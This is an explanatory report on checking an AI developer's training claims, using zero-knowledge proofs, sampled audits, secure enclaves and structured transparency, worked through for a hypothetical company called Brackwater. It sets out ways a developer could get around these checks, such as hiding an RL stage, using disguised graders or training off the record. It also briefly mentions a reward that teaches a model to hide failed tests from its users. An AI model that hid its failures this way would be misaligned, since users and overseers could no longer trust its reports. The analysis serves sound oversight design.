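Suppose Brackwater is about to pre-train its coding model. It first writes a training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. This lists the layers, the optimiser, the number format, the rule for choosing each batch of data and the seeds for any random choices. The company keeps the specification private and publishes one code:

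*h* = H(H(*specification*), *R*(*data*), *R*(*w₀*))

In this formula *w₀* stands for the starting weights and *R* for the root of a Merkle tree.

The checking program is public, but it is the same for every model and takes the specification as a private input. The inspector can therefore study the whole program without learning which architecture Brackwater uses. She could still work out the number of layers and the model's rough size. The formal version of the protocol also makes public the number of steps and the training schedule, which Brackwater might prefer to hide.

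### Records from the run

During training, Brackwater's chips hash six tables of numbers per layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. Each step's hashes are linked to the previous step's, so the company cannot later replace a step in the middle.

These hashes are useful only if repeating the step gives exactly the same numbers. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, which changes the rounding, so the company has to make them use a fixed order. This slows training more than any other part of the design.

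Brackwater produces all of these hashes itself, so it could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The design therefore adds a device on the cables between servers to hash the traffic. In the stronger version, the inspector owns the device. In the weaker version, a programmable network card in Brackwater's own servers hashes the traffic and signs the result, which is easier to install but also easier to subvert. When Brackwater later repeats a step of the run, the messages between its servers have to match the device's record.

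### The opening proof and later checks

The first proof links the specification to real computation. After Brackwater publishes *h*, the inspector picks training examples at random. Brackwater then runs one full step on them from the starting weights and proves that the step followed the specification.

That covers only the first step. A check of the rest could go like this:

1. When the run ends, the inspector signs the last link in the chain of hashes, which freezes the record.
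2. She reveals a random seed that she committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and which entries she will check.
3. For each chosen step, Brackwater loads the weights it saved and repeats the step on ordinary AI chips.
4. It feeds the results privately to the checking program, which confirms that they match the hashes and the network record.
5. The program recalculates only the chosen entries, and the company sends the inspector the proof.

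The last two stages account for most of the reduction in computation, because the compute-heavy cryptography covers a few thousand entries per table instead of the whole step. For a model the size of Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, sampling cuts the number of equations by a factor of roughly 100,000. The program also splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and writes the chip's rounding rules as equations. The proof therefore covers the arithmetic the chips performed, so Brackwater would not have to prove a fixed-point approximation of it.

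Repeating a past training step requires the model's weights from that point in the run. One saved copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes about 810 GB, so saving a copy for each of 100 steps takes about 81 TB. If Brackwater keeps only the copies from the latest 100 steps, the inspector has to check each batch of steps before the company deletes its copies.

### Claims that hold throughout the run

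Before training, the company can also commit to claims about the run. For a limit on compute, each step proof adds that step's operations *f*(*t*) to a public total:

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *f*(*t*), with *F*(*t*) ≤ *F*ₘₐₓ

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the absence of a phase such as reinforcement learning (RL) among the claims that a developer could make. To support this claim, a public program could read the private specification and count the steps that included RL, with a limit of zero. If the count passed zero, the company could not produce a valid proof. The company proves only the steps that the inspector selects, so the count is only as reliable as her sample.

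### How firm the estimates are

The figures below are for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from fixing the order of additions | 1.6–8.2% | Measurements on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | A projection for software that nobody has optimised yet |
| About 10,600 checks, nearly all of them small | 0.33% of the budget | A calculation from assumed proving speeds |
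| Size of the combined proof | About 200 KB | The usual size for this type of proof system |
| Time to a working proof of concept | About 36 months | The researchers' judgement |

Together the first two items add about 2–10% overhead, compared with the earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the computing needed by 500,000. But the slowdown measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs usually combine several, and for one of these the reproducible settings cut the speed of communication between chips by 64–89%. The paper suggests that custom software could avoid this loss.

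Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, so 36 months would be fast. Even then, a demonstration would not be ready until mid-2029, and a system that a regulator could require would take longer. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding page for further work by one of the design's authors, describes the most likely failure as finding only robust protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that are open to attack.

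### What 4,605 samples miss

The standard check opens 4,605 entries of a table. If a fraction *f* of the table is wrong, the chance that all the opened entries look correct is (1 − *f*)⁴⁶⁰⁵, by the sampling formula used earlier for Brackwater's log.

| Share of wrong entries | Chance that the check misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.1% | About 1% |
| 0.01% | About 63% |

Small deviations could matter, because RL may need to change only a small part of a model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) argues that training a random, sparse part of the network is enough for RL on problems with checkable answers. However, the 63% chance of escaping detection applies to a single table. If Brackwater put the same share of wrong entries in ten tables and the inspector sampled all ten, the chance of all ten escaping detection would be only about 1%.

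Choosing which steps to check is harder. Suppose the inspector fully checks 500 of a run's 100,000 steps, chosen at random. If a hidden RL stage replaced 1,000 steps, she would have a 99.3% chance of selecting at least one of them. If Brackwater hid the whole stage in one giant update, as in the enclave example, her chance would be 0.5%. She could not look for unusually large updates first, because she sees only hashes. To allow that, the protocol would have to publish the size of each update, and rivals might learn something from those sizes.

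A full-step check would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, so 500 checks would cost $7 million. Checking a compute limit might cost only $15,000–25,000, because extra compute leaves obvious mismatches, such as tables of the wrong shape from a larger model or extra network traffic from extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect detailed claims about the training procedure to need closer to 500 checks. For a no-RL claim, the proofs could therefore add about 7% of the training budget to the 2–10% overhead.

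### Missing pieces

No one has yet proved that backpropagation, the backward pass of training, was computed correctly for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The paper sets a first target of one million weights, about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and calls this the riskiest part of the plan. If it is impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol. The provers that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured in November 2026 still converted models to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic first.

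The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. Several of the strongest open models, including Kimi K2, work this way. The specification cannot list the calculations in advance because the router chooses them during the run. To include these models, the company would have to commit to every choice and prove that the router made it.

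Faulty hardware also makes cheating hard to identify. The paper estimates that a run of this size would contain between 100 and 1,000 silent calculation errors, each of which looks the same as a deliberate change. An inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest companies, but if she tolerated a few, Brackwater could hide changes among them.

### What a proof of RL would have to cover

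The base design does not include RL either, and Brackwater's rule depends on RL. The company cannot commit to rollouts before training, so the proof would also have to show how the model produced them.

In a common form of single-answer RL, the software compares each answer's score *Rᵢ* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores for the same problem:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the values of *A* are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The update makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely.

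To prove this update, Brackwater would have to commit to four more things:

- **Seeds.** A model chooses each word partly at random. Once the company has fixed the random seed, the same weights and problem always give the same answer.
- **Rollouts.** The proof has to confirm that the stored answers are the ones those weights and seeds produce. Otherwise, Brackwater could substitute answers written by an agent.
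- **Reference model.** Many recipes penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, so the proof needs that copy. Some recipes leave the penalty out.
- **Reward.** A fixed rule can go into the specification. If a trained model gives the scores, it needs a commitment to its own training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with fixed rules for maths and code, which happens to be the RL that Brackwater may lawfully do.

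Some parts of such a proof already exist. *Sable* (2026) proves text generation with seeded random choices and can handle mixture-of-experts layers, but only after converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces AI chips' results exactly without needing the chips, by copying the order in which they add numbers, but it does not hide the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), real-time proofs of text generation by frontier models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

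The proof would also have to cover the grader. The estimates assume that one chip can prove about a million equations a second. A test suite might run three billion instructions, which takes perhaps a second of ordinary computing. Each instruction needs at least one equation, so proving the test suite would take one chip at least 50 minutes. This would be manageable for a few hundred rollouts but impractical for millions.

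### No RL and no agentic RL

The simplest claim to prove is that a run used no RL. The public program would confirm that every step in the specification trains the model to predict text from a dataset, and that the company committed to the dataset before the run. The dataset therefore could not contain answers that the model wrote during the run.

Even this claim leaves Brackwater free to fine-tune on a model's successful attempts at long jobs, the loophole described earlier. The mathematics shows how close that comes to RL. In its simplest form, RL moves the weights in the direction

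average of *r* × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *r* is the score, *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to problem *x*, and ∇ log *p* is the change in the weights that makes this answer more likely. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the failures drop out. What remains is the direction that supervised fine-tuning on the successes would take. If Brackwater repeated the cycle many times, committing to each batch of successes as a new dataset, it could truthfully prove that none of the runs contained RL.

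A no-RL rule would therefore have to limit where the training examples come from. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can prove that a run kept to its data quotas and, where necessary, reveal rough counts without identifying individual examples. But it would still rely on Brackwater's records of where the examples came from.

Brackwater could not use a no-RL proof for its whole recipe, because its law permits RL on single-answer problems. It could use one for pre-training, which would rule out an agentic stage hidden before the start of its RL log. For the RL stage, it would have to prove that the rewards did not depend on a series of actions. That depends on the contents of thousands of private environments and reward functions, so the specification alone is not enough to prove it. The inspector and the company would have to agree on a public test and run it on those files inside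 the proof.

### A draft test

For each rollout, let *x* be the problem, *y* the model's answer, *g* the grader and *r* the score. The rollout passes if it meets four conditions:

1. Brackwater committed to *x* and *g* before the RL stage began.
2. Everything after *x* in the rollout is text that the current model produces from the committed seed.
3. The score equals *g*(*x*, *y*), and the grader can read nothing else.
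4. The update compares *r* only with the scores of other answers to the same problem.

A public count of failed rollouts would have to stay at zero.

Openly agentic training fails the second condition, because a tool's response is not the model's text. An easier but less reliable way to detect such responses is to look for gaps in the text used for training. The recipe in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) leaves retrieved text out of the training calculation, so that the model does not learn to predict words it did not generate. An agentic rollout treated this way would have gaps, while a lawful one would have a single unbroken stretch of trained text. But Brackwater could remove the gaps by training on the tool responses too, perhaps with some loss of quality.

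The long repair jobs that Brackwater split into single-output problems fail for two reasons. The second problem in each job contains the model's answer to the first, and that answer did not exist when the company made its commitments. The scores also depend on later steps, which breaks the third condition.

### How Brackwater could pass anyway

Before the RL stage, the company could collect transcripts from an earlier agent and commit to them as problems. Each transcript would end halfway through a job, and the grader would score the model's next action. Every rollout would meet all four conditions. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes similar training, in which the model samples several next turns from a given point and receives a score for each.

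It is unclear whether this should count as a violation. The model would learn to use tools, but no reward would depend on the outcome of a series of its own actions. A fifth condition could forbid problems that contain tool responses, but it would also forbid an ordinary problem in which a programmer pastes in an error message and asks for a fix.

The grader is the more serious weakness. A neural grader that predicts whether a long repair will succeed would meet the third condition, because it would read only *x* and *y*. The same trick could also fool the enclave's program. Used with the recorded transcripts, the grader would reward each action for its likely long-term result, which is close to agentic RL. The test would have to follow the commitment to the grader's own training to catch this.

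An AI classifier might recognise such graders better than fixed conditions could. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes AI systems that would read sensitive material and release only a harmless result, and estimates that these are one to four years away. It warns that they would need better resistance to inputs designed to manipulate them. The classifier would have to be public in this kind of proof, so Brackwater could test disguised graders on its own copy until one passed. A secure enclave at least lets the inspector keep some of her tests secret.

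The draft test would also reject some lawful training, because no program can recalculate *r* if people score the answers during preference tuning. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows, using a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no general zero-knowledge method exists for computations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement or the web. A proof becomes possible if the source signs each reply. Brackwater's raters could sign their scores, but a signature would not show whether a rater had judged one answer or the outcome of a long job.

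Passing the test would reveal little about the environments. The public record would show roughly how many steps used RL and when they took place, and rivals would learn from the test that every grader runs without outside information. If the inspector asked for a single count of failures instead of separate counts by type of grader, she would not learn how much of the RL used unit tests, exact answers or neural judges.

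### Runs outside the proof

Even a perfect test covers only the run that Brackwater declared. The company could train an agent at another data centre and sell that model instead. The inspector could catch this by checking that the model on sale matches the final weights in the proof. But Brackwater could also fine-tune the declared model on the hidden agent's successful repairs, and every proof would still be valid.

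The network device would not detect the hidden run at a different site. It might also miss a run in the same building, because it records only traffic between servers, and RL on a small coding model could fit on the eight chips of a single server.

Baker and colleagues suggest finding undeclared runs by comparing a data centre's declared work with outside measurements such as its power use. They also consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. MIRI's network-monitoring system would use zero-knowledge proofs only as a fallback, if they mature.

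## Combining the methods through structured transparency

A full inspection needs several methods, because a proof cannot reveal a training run that Brackwater never declared, and an engineer who knows about that run cannot check 10,000 log entries from memory. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for deciding which method should handle each piece of information. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge.

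The aim of structured transparency is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets officials count votes without learning how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what else is in it.

For Brackwater, the rules might let the regulator learn whether any reward depended on a series of actions, while the public and rivals learn only the verdict. Brackwater should not learn the inspector's hidden tests before it seals its records.

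### Why secrets are hard to share

Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles:

- **Copying.** Anyone who receives information can pass it on. Once the inspector has Brackwater's reward functions, no technical barrier stops her from using them elsewhere.
- **Bundling.** Useful facts often come attached to private ones. A driver's licence shows a barman the customer's name as well as her age, but he would not trust a date of birth cut out of the card. A reward function likewise shows whether it scores a single output, but also how Brackwater keeps its model from cheating.
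- **Recursive oversight.** A trusted third party can solve the first two problems, but then it knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to watch it. An inspectorate that had read five developers' recipes might know more about training than any of the five.

Copies can also leak through carelessness. Chiesa and colleagues cite a DeepSeek database with over a million log entries, including chat histories, that anyone could open without a password.

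*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, which arises because whoever stores information can change it before handing it over. The paper also applies the framework to AI, and one of its examples is a project, backed by three governments, to let outside researchers audit recommendation algorithms at Twitter and Microsoft without receiving copies.

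Bluemke and colleagues borrow a division of AI systems into three groups: the model itself, the material for analysing its risks, and the material for replicating it. Researchers can often study a model's behaviour by sending it questions. Brackwater's inspector, however, needs the training process and code, which belong to the third group and which a rival would need to build the same assistant. A recipe inspection is therefore harder than most of the audits Bluemke and colleagues describe.

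### Five requirements

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components. In Brackwater's inspection they would mean the following:

- **Input privacy:** the inspector's program can process the logs without her seeing them.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work back from the result to the rest of the recipe. A bare "complied" meets this requirement, but an exact count of database tasks does not.
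- **Input verification:** the inspector can check that the logs are the ones Brackwater recorded during training.
- **Output verification:** she can check that the agreed program produced the verdict.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the arrangement alone, for example by replacing the program or reopening the records a year later.

The main technical tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic so that no single record changes it noticeably. This would suit a published estimate of how much of Brackwater's training involved databases. It is less suitable for finding rare violations, because the noise hides the small differences the inspector is looking for. If the noise were typically about ten, a count could distinguish 200 banned units from none, but not two from none.

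Cryptography can enforce flow governance by requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the data. Brackwater could split the key to its sealed records into three parts, keep one, and give one each to the regulator and an independent laboratory. If any two parts were enough to open the records, Brackwater could not block an inspection that the regulator and the laboratory both supported, and the regulator could not open the records alone.

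### What each method covers

The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Method | Input privacy | Output privacy | Input verification | Output verification | Flow governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality law | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Vetted inspector who reads the files | No | Partly | Partly | If others trust her | No |
| Commitment with random openings | For unopened records | No | Detects later edits | No | No |
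| Secure enclave | Yes | If the answer is short | No | If the chip is secure | Partly |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | If the statement is narrow | Against a commitment | Yes | No |
| Chip accounting and staff interviews | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

No method meets all five requirements, and the methods are weakest at input verification, because a company can commit to false records and still produce a valid proof about them. Only evidence from outside the records, such as chip use or an engineer's account, can expose a training stage that the company left out of them.

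### One inspection from start to finish

A combined inspection of Brackwater could have five stages:

1. **Agreement.** The regulator sets the question: did any reward depend on more than one output? Brackwater reads the public part of the inspection program, and an independent laboratory reviews the hidden tests.
2. **Commitment.** Brackwater commits to its RL records before and during training.
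3. **Automated check.** Inside an enclave, the program answers the question for each of the 10,000 units in the log with "yes", "no" or "unclear". It releases any "yes" units and a list of up to 60 unclear ones.
4. **Opening.** A vetted inspector reads the unclear units on Brackwater's premises. The company opens each one against its commitment.
5. **Finding.** The regulator publishes the verdict and describes what it has withheld.

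Suppose the program answers "no" for 9,940 units and "unclear" for 60. Some of the 60 might use a neural grader whose own training matters, and others might contain a tool response that a programmer pasted into the problem. The list of unclear units can carry at most about 525 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for a separate yes or no on every unit. If more than 60 units were unclear, Brackwater would have to explain or reformat its records before the inspection could continue.

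If each unit took two hours to read, an invented figure, the inspector would need 120 hours to read the 60 units. Reading the whole log by hand would take her about ten working years.

| Stage | What Brackwater learns | What the inspector learns | What the public and rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The question and the public tests | The format of the logs | The question |
| Commitment | Nothing new | The number of records and when the company sealed them | Nothing, if only the regulator receives the commitments |
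| Automated check | Which units the program could not classify | The same list, but not the contents | Nothing |
| Opening | What she asks about | The contents of up to 60 environments and their graders | Nothing |
| Finding | The verdict | Nothing new | The verdict, the number of units opened and the kinds of detail withheld |

In total, the inspector sees at most 1.5% of Brackwater's 4,000 environments, less than half of what she could see by opening 150 at random. But the program selects unusual environments, which may contain some of the company's most original graders.

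*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests dividing sensitive information among several auditors. Three inspectors could read 20 units each, so none could reveal all 60. However, if one long repair job were split among different inspectors, they might not notice that the pieces belonged together.

The regulator should state in the published finding whether the verdict depends on withheld evidence and what nobody checked, such as training at other sites. It could also add the model to a public registry of the kind Bluemke and colleagues propose. Customers could then confirm that the assistant they use is the one the regulator inspected. This requires the audit software and the customers' software to work together, so Bluemke and colleagues want both to follow open standards, as the internet does.

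The list of unclear units also lets Brackwater infer which kinds of training the program recognises, which could help the company disguise a banned stage the next year. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a similar cheat, in which a company that can see an auditor's questions changes some of its answers to pass, without changing the model it sells. The regulator should therefore replace some of its hidden tests before each inspection.

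### Six layers of verification

Each stage depends on the one before it, so if the program misreads the logs, the inspector opens the wrong units and the regulator publishes the wrong verdict. Baker and colleagues expect individual methods to fail, so they propose six layers, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully developed. The last column shows how ready they think each layer is.

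| Layer | Possible use at Brackwater | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Sign records of what the chips ran | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the log | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Compare power use with the declared work | Has unsolved technical problems |
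| Whistleblower programmes | Let engineers report a hidden stage | Ready to set up, but effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Simple and already used elsewhere, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the developer's help | Already used elsewhere, but effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it. Suppose the regulator has a 95% chance of finding an agentic stage in the declared log but a 30% chance of detecting an undeclared run. To cheat, Brackwater would use an undeclared run, so the regulator's chance of catching it would be 30%. Three independent layers that each had a 30% chance of detecting the run would raise this to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

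The layers would probably not be fully independent, though. Brackwater could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by telling only five loyal engineers about the run. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, but RL on a small coding model needs far fewer people. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so a run of Brackwater's size could escape several layers at once.

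The hardware layers have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security technologies. If the flaws were in the chips themselves, developers might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

OpenMined is more optimistic. Its *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* tells the US government that privacy tools have reached "an appropriate level of maturity" for outside access to internal AI systems. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially. The two views differ partly because OpenMined has mostly worked with willing organisations, while Baker and colleagues consider governments determined to hide a violation. A company with a product to protect falls somewhere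 between these cases, so a regulator could use enclaves now but shouldn't rely on them alone.

Baker and colleagues also suggest what to do if the evidence remains ambiguous after a closer look. The regulator could ask for clarification, then open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, pause some of the developer's computers and finally impose partial penalties. Brackwater would then have less to gain from keeping its records confusing.

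### Who sets the question

Structured transparency can enforce a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and advise asking who an information flow is ideal for. Critics can fairly object that a developer with lawyers and engineers will usually negotiate a better deal than an inspector who depends on the developer's cooperation. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and AI companies.

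A source told Reuters that the intellectual property that companies most want to protect can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge risk. At Brackwater, the overlap is almost complete. The company could propose that the program check whether any rollout contained more than one output. This sounds reasonable and would protect its reward functions, but the program would clear every long repair job that Brackwater had split into single-output problems.

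The law could reduce this advantage by fixing the question and requiring the same program for every developer. Brackwater could still object that an answer would leak too much, but the independent laboratory would decide. Bluemke and colleagues also discuss "regulatory markets", in which different interest groups could submit their own tests for developers to run on their own machines. This would bring in questions that neither Brackwater nor the regulator had thought of, but every extra answer would reveal a little more of the recipe. Developers could also lobby together for a weak standard question, which would be worse than one company winning a concession.

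### Errors in a complicated system

The combined inspection depends on a log format, commitment software, an enclave, a search program and several groups of people. If the software that converts Brackwater's logs accidentally dropped the field that records tool responses, the commitments would still match and the enclave would still run the correct program, but openly agentic rollouts would look lawful.

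Planting known violations in a test log would catch this error, but it cannot rule out rarer ones. With 20 planted violations, a program that misses about 14% of similar ones would still find them all about 5% of the time. The test also doesn't show whether the program would catch tricks that the regulator has not imagined.

The inspector could check for errors by opening a random sample of the units the program had cleared. If 2% of them were banned, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. But a sample that size would nearly double the number of units she sees. It would probably be worthwhile in a first inspection, when nobody knows how well the program works, and the regulator could reduce the sample later.

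Staff interviews are also valuable because they do not depend on the software. If the software wrongly returns a clean result, for whatever reason, an engineer can still contradict it by mentioning months of work on multi-step tools.

### When a person does better

A fixed program can only detect problems that someone thought to look for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Similarly, if a lawful single-output reward taught the model to hide failed tests from its users, Brackwater's program would miss it, but an inspector who could read the code freely might notice.

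Defenders of a narrow question usually argue that the law covers only agentic RL and that an open-ended search would expose far more of the recipe. Wide access is also not proof of anything, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says. Even Apollo Research wants some structure, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer.

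Some specific claims still need a person to check them. A fixed program would struggle to answer Apollo's question at OpenAI, whether training rewarded subversion, because the incentive might come from several rewards that look harmless separately. Brackwater's neural graders pose the same problem.

A human inspector can design a new test after seeing the first result, question the engineer who wrote a strange function, and look for runs missing from the log. Baker and colleagues think AI agents might eventually do some of this and then have their memories wiped, but they consider it unclear when agents will be reliable enough. Until then, the regulator could leave the 10,000 units to the program and give one inspector two weeks of open-ended access each year. She would remember more of the recipe than someone who had read only 60 units, so she should face the longest wait before joining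 a rival.
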